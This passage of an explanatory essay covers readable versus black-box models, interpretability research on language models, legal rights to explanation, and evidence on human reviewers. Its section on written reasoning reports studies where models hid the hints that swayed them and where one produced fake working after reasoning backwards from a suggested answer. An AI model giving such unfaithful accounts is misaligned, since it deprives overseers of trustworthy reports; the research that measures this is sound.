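The Rashomon set argument gives reason to expect that a readable model can be as accurate as a black box, but doesn't guarantee it. If the data contain a pattern that only a complicated model can capture, every model in the set will be complicated. Because nobody can know this without checking, Rudin proposed barring operators from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well. Rudin also proposed a weaker rule, which would require anyone selling a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Even the weaker rule would have caught the bank in Kroll's kind of review,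 where nobody had compared the vendor's model with a five-weight table.

### Where readable models lose

These arguments are seven or eight years old, and both kinds of model have improved since. Many of the newer readable models are versions of the *generalized additive model*, which statisticians introduced in the 1980s and which replaces each weight with a curve:

score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

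Each curve can bend however the data require, and anyone can print it. The old credit table that awarded points for time at an address is one such curve. (It also shows that printing a curve doesn't make it sensible.)

What a plain sum can't capture is a feature whose effect depends on another feature. The small unit in the loan example was like this, because the points the applicant lost for her credit use depended on how long she had been in her job. Some newer additive models, such as the explainable boosting machine, include terms for selected pairs of features. The unit then becomes a grid that a loan officer can read:

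| Credit limit in use | New in the job | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | −60 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | −120 | −90 | −60 | 0 |

Ten features form 45 pairs, and a patient auditor could read a grid for each pair. The same features form 120 groups of three, and each group needs a stack of grids. A readable model should therefore lose the most accuracy where many features matter jointly.

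In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 tabular data sets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Readable models did worse in *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark by Erickson and colleagues with 51 data sets, where linear models ranked near the bottom and the explainable boosting machine ranked behind the leading gradient boosting methods.

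The two results are compatible because a ranking doesn't show how large the gaps are. A model that scores a tenth of a point below the others on every data set still ranks last. But small gaps can matter to a large operator. If a bank decides on 100,000 applications a year, a gap of half a percentage point means 500 more mistakes, including loans refused to people who would have repaid.

However, the measured loss of accuracy may not be real. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk was following a true pattern in the hospital's records. In a test on more records from the same hospital, the asthma rule would have improved the model's score, and deleting it would have seemed to make the model less accurate. Someone who can read the model can find such rules, but in a comparison of test scores they make the black box look better. Nobody knows how often this happens in lending,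 but the possibility is a reason not to pursue the last half point of accuracy regardless of how much readability is lost.

### Features and circuits

A language model starts from text, which has no columns with agreed meanings, so researchers who want to read the model have to find its meaningful parts themselves.

According to Anthropic (2023), neurons, the small units that make up the network, turn out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. In one image model, the same neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to spread each concept over several neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several concepts.

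Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, got around this by using a substitute to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

1. They trained a second network to reproduce what the model's neurons do, using 30 million new units called *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes each one more likely to stand for a single idea.
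2. They read the passages of text that activated a feature most and gave it a label, such as "Texas".
3. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature pushed later features up or down. Extra terms made up for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce.
4. They dropped the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. The remaining diagram is a proposed *circuit*, a chain of steps from the prompt to the answer.
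5. They went back to the original model, suppressed or swapped a group of features, and checked whether the answer changed as the diagram predicted.

In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate step representing the state, since a model that had only memorised "Dallas, Austin" would have had no such step to change.

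Another case is closer to the decisions people worry about. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked what other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word wasn't in the prompt. When researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would point to a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts. A doctor could use this information to assess the model's suggestion.

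### A sum done two ways at once

The study's best-known example is 36 + 59. The researchers found that the model used two parallel paths rather than adding 6 and 9, writing 5, carrying 1, and adding the tens, as taught in school. One path estimated the total, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, and had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

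The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year next. Volume 1 was published in 1960, so the model could get the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

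They then asked the model how it had got 95, and its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Nothing in training forced the model's explanations to match its calculations. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned the two separately, picking up explanations from texts in which people explain sums and learning to do sums through whatever adjustments reduced its errors.

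### How far the tracing gets

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they estimate that even these reveal only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The diagrams also don't explain the model's attention, the part that moves information from one place in the text to another. They therefore can't show why the model responded to one phrase in a prompt and not another, which is often what someone would want to know about how a model handled a letter to a benefits office.

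The method is also slow. When it works at all, a trained person usually needs an hour or two to get the overall picture of one diagram. A loan officer with a day's files to get through has far less time for each.

Lindsey and colleagues think there is a "very significant likelihood" that the method would miss the computation that mattered for safety, so a search that finds nothing is only modest evidence that nothing is wrong. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes the strategies that models learn in training as arriving "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Kroll would object to the word "inscrutable", and the study supports a milder one, since the developers went on to work out some of those strategies.

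Researchers can also find things in a model that aren't there. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and ran the standard analysis, which found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The analysis checked many spots without correcting for the fact that some would seem active by chance. If each of 10,000 spots has a one in 1,000 chance of seeming active by accident, about ten will. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that many of the field's influential methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. They want researchers to test each explanation against definite alternatives and to state how uncertain it is. Swapping Texas for California is roughly this kind of test, though they warn that even causal analyses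 can mislead.

### Single neurons again

In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons, which the field had given up on. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations built from ordinary neurons needed no more parts than those built from one common kind of learned feature. If that holds, researchers don't need to train an imperfect substitute first.

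*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in the autumn by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, makes the boldest claim. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% made no sense yet.

Cammarata thinks the field has mistaken related functions that a neuron develops over time for unrelated ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these functions were unrelated, but each developed from the one before.

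The essay presents its view as a working hypothesis and cautions against relying on the 90% figure, with good reason. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An analyst could count that as one job or three, depending on how weak a response they include and how broadly they define a "job".

A companion paper from the same company relies less on such judgements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" that sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only that description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from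 random text with 95% accuracy. A vague or invented description would fail this test. Some neurons still had several unrelated roles.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for two things that seem unrelated, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Single facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related ideas.

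Knowing that a neuron "adds John" only partly explains a model's output, because a neuron can make the same contribution for several different reasons. A person who asks why a model reached its output usually wants to know those reasons. Anyone using these results to explain a decision would therefore need to know both what the neuron contributed and why.

In a reply to Goodfire, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons each must keep on each token (a word or part of one) to limit the rise in its error to Goodfire's 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, reading 286,000 descriptions would take more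 than three days for a single token, though a particular answer may well depend on far fewer neurons. The reply doesn't test the 90% claim, but inneratom-ai plans to do that next.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), from the same team at Anthropic, tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model.

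### What written reasoning leaves out

Reading what a model writes takes much less work than reading its insides. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This is better evidence than the account of 36 + 59, which came after the answer. Later words depend on earlier ones, so steps written before the answer are part of the calculation. But the layers also do a great deal of computation between one word and the next, and none of it has to appear in the text.

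Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and planting a hint is artificial, but this is one of the few tests in which researchers know part of the true cause of an answer and can compare it with the written account.

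Lindsey and colleagues also found, by tracing a model's internal computation, that its written working could misrepresent how it reached an answer. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked the answer out by hand and got 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, as though it had calculated it. (In radians, the cosine is about 0.76.) The trace showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8. Nobody could have learned this from the text, which looked like ordinary working.

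A model's written reasoning is better evidence that a factor influenced a decision than that it didn't. If the reasoning cites a claimant's postcode as a reason for marking her down, an auditor should take that seriously, but the auditor learns little if the postcode isn't mentioned. Suppose postcodes influence half of a model's refusals, and the reasoning mentions them in a quarter of those cases and never otherwise. Out of 100 refusals, 50 depend on the postcode, and the reasoning mentions it in about 12. Of the other 88, 38 still depended on it, so finding no mention of the postcode lowers the probability that it influenced a refusal only from 50% to 43%.

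If operators train models to write more acceptable reasoning, that reasoning may become less revealing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run in which penalising the written reasoning had this effect.

Newer models may also rely less on written reasoning. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now puts less effort into explaining networks completely and more into methods that could soon catch misbehaviour by inspecting a model's internal activity.

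### What is left of the mismatch

For tables of data, operators can often avoid most of the mismatch that Burrell described with little loss of accuracy, and when they don't, the opacity is largely their choice. Kroll is right about these cases. They also suggest that banks could follow Pasquale's stronger rule, that a bank should lose some of its privileges if it can't explain its lending, without giving up much accuracy. A bank may be an exception, but it can only find out by building the best readable model it can and measuring how much accuracy it loses. Even a readable model doesn't show why its patterns hold, as the old table of points for time at an address demonstrated.

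No readable model can do the work of a language model, so the choice is whether to use one at all for a given decision. Language models are becoming less opaque, though it is hard to say how fast. In 2023, by Cammarata's account, a project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons, even on its most generous measure. The gap between that figure and 90% reflects different models, better tools and looser definitions of what counts as one job, in unknown proportions. If the new results hold up, Burrell's digit reader, with its meaningless patches, was a poor guide to larger networks. Cammarata trained improved versions of an old image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size.

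Knowing what a model's parts do is not enough to explain why it gave a particular answer. That requires an account of how thousands of parts combined, and the best published success rate for such accounts is a quarter of prompts, reported in March 2025 for a small model. It also requires access to the model's weights. The neuron studies at Goodfire and Anthropic, and the reply that counted neurons, used models that anyone can download. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, regrets that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on models whose designs are secret. An employment department that rents such a model can't look inside it, however good the methods become, so part of what seems to be Burrell's problem is again Pasquale's problem of secrecy.

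An auditor with access to a model's internals could ask a narrower question than why it gave an answer, such as whether features for nationality affected a draft ruling. Researchers can sometimes answer questions like this now by suppressing the features and running the case again. A changed ruling is evidence that the features affected it, but if the ruling stays the same, nationality may still have had an effect through some part of the model that the method doesn't detect.

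## Whether a human reviewer or an explanation restores control

An applicant rejected by a bank can't suppress features in the bank's model to see what mattered. Most laws on automated decisions offer her two simpler remedies: review by a person and an explanation of the result. Both assume that people who see a model's output, or the reasons for it, can tell when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption many times and often found that it fails.

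### What the law requires

In the EU, the main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An operator may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An operator that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

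In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for operators to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. After failing to get a loan, a woman the judgment calls OQ asked SCHUFA about her data. It told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy when she asked which factors it used and how it weighted them. It also said the banks made the decisions. The German court that heard her case saw that, if that were right, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it didn't decide anything, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

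The CJEU (2023) held that producing the score was itself the decision, because a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Article 22 therefore still applies when a loan officer reviews the score but nearly always follows it. The court did not set a threshold, so it is unclear whether Article 22 would apply if officers departed from the score in, say, one case in five.

A second case settled what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit firm told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she needed much more, including the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other people's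 scores from the surrounding months to check hers against.

The Court of Justice ruled differently in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). It held that sending someone a formula does not satisfy Article 15, because most people can't understand it. The operator must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result could be enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse the operator from explaining it.

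In the loan example, "you would have scored 402 with one fewer credit application" is an explanation of this kind. The bank can give it without interpreting the model, so the ruling doesn't force anyone to use a readable model. It also doesn't require the bank to say why recent applications should count against a borrower.

The court also held in the same judgment that an operator claiming a trade secret must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the court held that such a blanket rule is incompatible with the GDPR. This answers part of Pasquale's complaint, since a firm can no longer refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret. But somebody has to bring a case, and that can take years. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018,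 and the court ruled in December 2023.

These rights could soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that it would replace the general ban in Article 22 with something looser. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states' agreed position, announced on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), would make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, though KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that the announcement leaves open how far this goes. The existing articles still apply, as Parliament has yet to settle its own position. It expects to do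 so in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

### Newer rules on oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates the reviewer's job more directly. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and recruitment software. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Under the same article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires operators to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

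Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions that are based on the output of most listed high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human made the final decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 might miss.

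An amendment to the Act has given operators more time to prepare. The Council approved it in June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported, and it came into force in July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as credit and hiring, and the later one to AI built into regulated products. The provisions that would get fixed dates include the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, according to Digital Policy Alert. Article 86 is in another chapter, but it depends on the same list of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

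The applicant in the loan example lives in Britain, where the law has moved the other way. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that took effect in February 2026. They generally allow a bank to automate a significant decision completely, unless the decision uses especially sensitive data such as health records. The bank must tell the applicant about the decision and let her respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. These safeguards apply whenever there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. An officer who spends two minutes on each file and never disagrees with the score would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

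American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit for decades. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. They may not just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that this duty applies even if a lender's model is too complex to explain. But the official commentary on the regulation doesn't require lenders to say how or why a factor counted against someone. They may write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short. A customer scored by the old table of points for time at an address could read that phrase and conclude that she should stay where she was, when moving would have raised her score.

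### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

An applicant can use an explanation to spot a wrong fact in her file or to plan her next application. Legislators and companies often also expect explanations to help reviewers notice when a model has gone wrong. Kroll doubted this because a wrong output can come with a plausible explanation.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiments. In them, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either a simple formula with all its weights or only the model's inputs and estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its estimates, so they did understand it. But they followed those estimates no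 more closely than other participants did when doing so would have helped them. When the model badly overpriced an unusual flat, people who could see the weights were worse at correcting the error.

The researchers suggest that the extra numbers overloaded the participants, who then paid less attention to the unusual flat. The participants were not estate agents and had little to lose. Still, the result is evidence that a readable model does not automatically make its reviewer competent. Readable models help experts who have time to study the rules, as with the asthma patients, but checking one case after another is a different task.

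*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) found that biased models can mislead even trained clinicians. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the likely causes. On their own, they were right 73% of the time. A reasonably good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with an explanation, an image showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced it. Deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

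The images were supposed to expose the biased models by highlighting parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis. About two thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be systematically biased, which may partly explain why they missed the bias. The study used written cases, and a clinician at a bedside would have more information. It also tested only one kind of explanation, an image that shows which parts of the X-ray influenced the model's diagnosis but not how they influenced it.

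Language models make the problem worse because they also write fluent explanations for wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. People relied more on the model's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. But they relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

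Training may not be enough to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. The trial shows that trained doctors with over twelve minutes per case still missed many errors. It doesn't show that they would have done better with no advice, because the comparison group also saw advice, only without planted errors.

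The experiments that found a benefit suggest that explanations help when they make an AI's answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced blind reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. They did little when the maze was easy, or when checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze. Sources work in a similar way, because a reader can open them and see whether they support the answer.

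In the loan example, an officer with the payment records can easily check "two missed payments, minus 80 points" because it identifies the relevant line. A Shapley value for "pattern of spending" gives the officer nothing to look up. A bank that wants to use explanations to catch errors should therefore choose ones that refer to verifiable facts, even if another method describes the model's calculation more completely.

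### A reviewer can add errors

Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer checks every case and corrects 30 of the errors, but also overturns 60 correct decisions. There are now 130 errors, 70 that the reviewer missed and 60 that the reviewer introduced, so the review has made the results worse.

This reviewer is not hopeless. They overturned 30% of the wrong decisions and less than 7% of the right ones, so they were four and a half times as likely to intervene when the model was wrong. That isn't enough, because there are nine times as many right decisions to spoil. If *N* is the number of cases, *E* the number the model gets wrong, *c* the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of right decisions the reviewer overturns, then

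errors left = *E* − *c* × *E* + *w* × (*N* − *E*)

The reviewer reduces the total only if *c*/*w* is greater than (*N* − *E*)/*E*, which here is 9. The more accurate the model is, the better the reviewer has to be to justify checking every case. The ratio would have to exceed about 2.3 for a model that errs in 30% of cases, and 99 for one that errs in 1%.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform the human alone when the human was the better of the two, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

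The kind of error matters as well as the total number. Suppose all 90 of the reviewer's changes turned refusals into loans. Thirty good borrowers get a car, and 60 people take on a debt they won't repay. Someone who thinks a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a default would call this an improvement, and many people would accept a worse ratio than that to avoid jailing the innocent. But the operator should then say that the reviewer is there to favour one kind of error over the other, and it can't claim that the reviewer makes the decisions more accurate.

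Reviewers may also start to care about different things. Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran a series of experiments on people who use risk scores. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), online participants predicted whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw a risk score were less accurate than the score alone, and they responded to it differently for Black and white defendants.

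Their later study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), asked 2,140 members of the public to make decisions instead of predictions. Some decided whether to release defendants and others whether to grant government loans for home improvements. These decisions involve more than risk, since jail harms people and the loans exist to help those who need them. Participants gave risk more weight when they were shown a risk score. In the bail task this widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%, and in the loan task it cut the aid they granted by 8.3%.

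These participants were not judges or officials, who have their own training and habits. But if officials react the same way, even a perfectly accurate score could make their decisions worse. The usual argument for having a person in the loop is that they can consider what the model leaves out, and the score seems to distract them from those factors.

### Green's case against mandatory oversight

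In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require some form of human oversight and argued more generally that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. Green also argued that because everyone assumes people can, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt systems that they should reject.

Suppose a benefits agency wants software to flag fraudulent claims, but its tests show that one flag in three is wrong. Letting the software stop payments by itself would probably cause an outcry, so the agency requires a caseworker to confirm each flag. This seems to answer the objection, and nobody asks whether the caseworker catches the wrong flags. When an innocent family loses its income, the agency can blame the caseworker who confirmed the flag. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person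 in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Under the tracing condition, the caseworker would count as the responsible person only if they understood what the software could do.

Green wants to move the burden from the reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then get to examine and approve the plan before the agency adopted it.

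Defenders of human review can reply that most of the experiments tested it under poor conditions. Participants saw unfamiliar cases, had little information beyond what the model had, and had to check every case. With better training, more time, real authority and fewer, well-chosen cases, the results might differ.

The arithmetic supports this reply, at least for choosing cases. Suppose the bank sends the reviewer only the 200 cases about which the model is least certain, and these contain 60 of its 100 errors. A reviewer who is as good as before now does more good than harm. At 200 files a day, an officer needed five days to review all 1,000 cases. Spending the same five days on the selected 200 allows twelve minutes per file. The last row of the table assumes that the extra time helps.

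| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Right decisions overturned | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reviewer checks all 1,000 cases | 30 | 60 | 130 |
| Same reviewer checks the 200 least certain cases | 18 | 9 | 91 |
| Reviewer has more time for those 200 and does better | 36 | 7 | 71 |

Reviewing only selected cases leaves 40 errors in the 800 that nobody checks. It also works only if the model assigns low confidence to the cases it tends to get wrong. The model that rated asthma patients as low-risk might have done so with high confidence.

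Breast cancer screening provides the strongest evidence that selective review can work. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this procedure or to one in which an AI first scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read most of the scans and two read the riskiest, with the AI's marks to help them. The AI procedure cut the number of readings by 44%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that fewer women in the AI group went on to develop cancer between screenings (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). The difference was too small to prove that the new procedure was better on this measure, but it was no worse. Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers at screening without sending a larger share of healthy women for more tests.

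The radiologists had advantages that a loan officer lacks. They could look at the scan itself, not just a score. Their profession also learns which women turned out to have cancer, including many it had cleared, while a bank never learns which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Independent information also seems to have mattered in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible child neglect use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. A software fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault and overriding the highest scores required a supervisor's approval. Staff had heard the caller's allegations, which the model did not use, and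 could look up the family's records themselves.

The evidence for training is weaker, given the results from Pakistan. Reviewers may also lose their skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may explain the drop. But a bank that relies on its officers to catch a model's errors should worry if they no longer assess any applications by themselves.

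The reply is right that oversight can work, but Green's main demand still holds: operators should have to produce evidence that it does. An organisation chart doesn't show whether a reviewer is more like the Swedish radiologists or the caseworker who clicks "confirm". A bank could test its officers by putting files with known errors into their queue and counting how many they catch, much as airports test baggage screeners by adding images of fake weapons to the scans. Article 14 of the AI Act requires overseers to be able to override a system, but it doesn't set a share of errors that they must catch.

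There is more reason to expect human review to work after a complaint than as a routine sign-off. When the applicant contests her score because one of the missed payments belongs to somebody else, she identifies the case that needs review and brings evidence the model didn't have. The officer can correct the error without special insight into the model. The British rules and Article 22 guarantee this kind of human intervention. But it depends on people knowing that something is wrong, and applicants are unlikely to complain about loans that should have been refused.

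### Judging systems by their results

If reviewers miss errors and explanations don't help them much, regulators could focus on how systems affect people. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) gives the philosophical case for this.

Taylor starts from the reasons people want explanations, which are to judge whether a decision was fair, to pursue their own goals, and to see whether a system harms society. To serve these purposes, an explanation has to identify something without which the decision would have been different, and do so at the right level of detail. Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage because she has no long record of loans. Knowing this reason tells her what to change. To judge whether the refusal was fair, she would also need to know why the record matters. It might be evidence that people handle credit responsibly, or just a sign that they come from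 wealthy families.

Taylor sees three obstacles to a general right to such explanations. The factors that made a difference inside a complex model may be impossible to find. Asking a model for its reasons may make no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained. And the right would require far more openness from companies than anyone ever asked of bank managers or actuaries. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, as people often judge institutions whose motives they can't establish. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough reason to act, whatever the cause.

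The first obstacle is less serious for models like the one in the loan example, because the Court of Justice has since indicated that rerunning the model on a changed file may give an adequate explanation. This method is harder to use with a language model, whose output may depend on the wording of a letter as well as the facts in it.

The second obstacle disappears if the question is put to the bank, which decided to count loan records and can have reasons for doing so. Taylor replies that companies usually hide their reasons too. But that opacity comes from secrecy, which a law can do something about. The third obstacle is real, though a duty to report outcomes would also require information that banks have never had to publish.

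Outcomes are the better evidence of unfairness between groups, such as the gap between groups A and B, but much worse evidence about one person. A bank with excellent error rates may still have counted someone else's missed payment against the applicant, and she can't use statistics to discover the mistake or to plan. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect people's autonomy.

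Statistics are also of limited use for small groups. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 5% of good borrowers overall, but 3 of the 20 (15%) who recently arrived from one country. Even if the bank treated these 20 like everyone else, it would refuse three or more of them about one time in 13 by chance, so a regulator couldn't conclude much from the higher rate. An explanation that mentioned "foreign address history" in all three cases would be a useful clue.

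Outcome rules should therefore not replace explanations. The two catch different errors, and the bank can follow the rules and give explanations without anyone understanding the model's internal calculation. If regulators have to set priorities, they should put results first where a system could harm many people in the same way. Individual explanations matter most where the applicant can correct a fact or change her behaviour.

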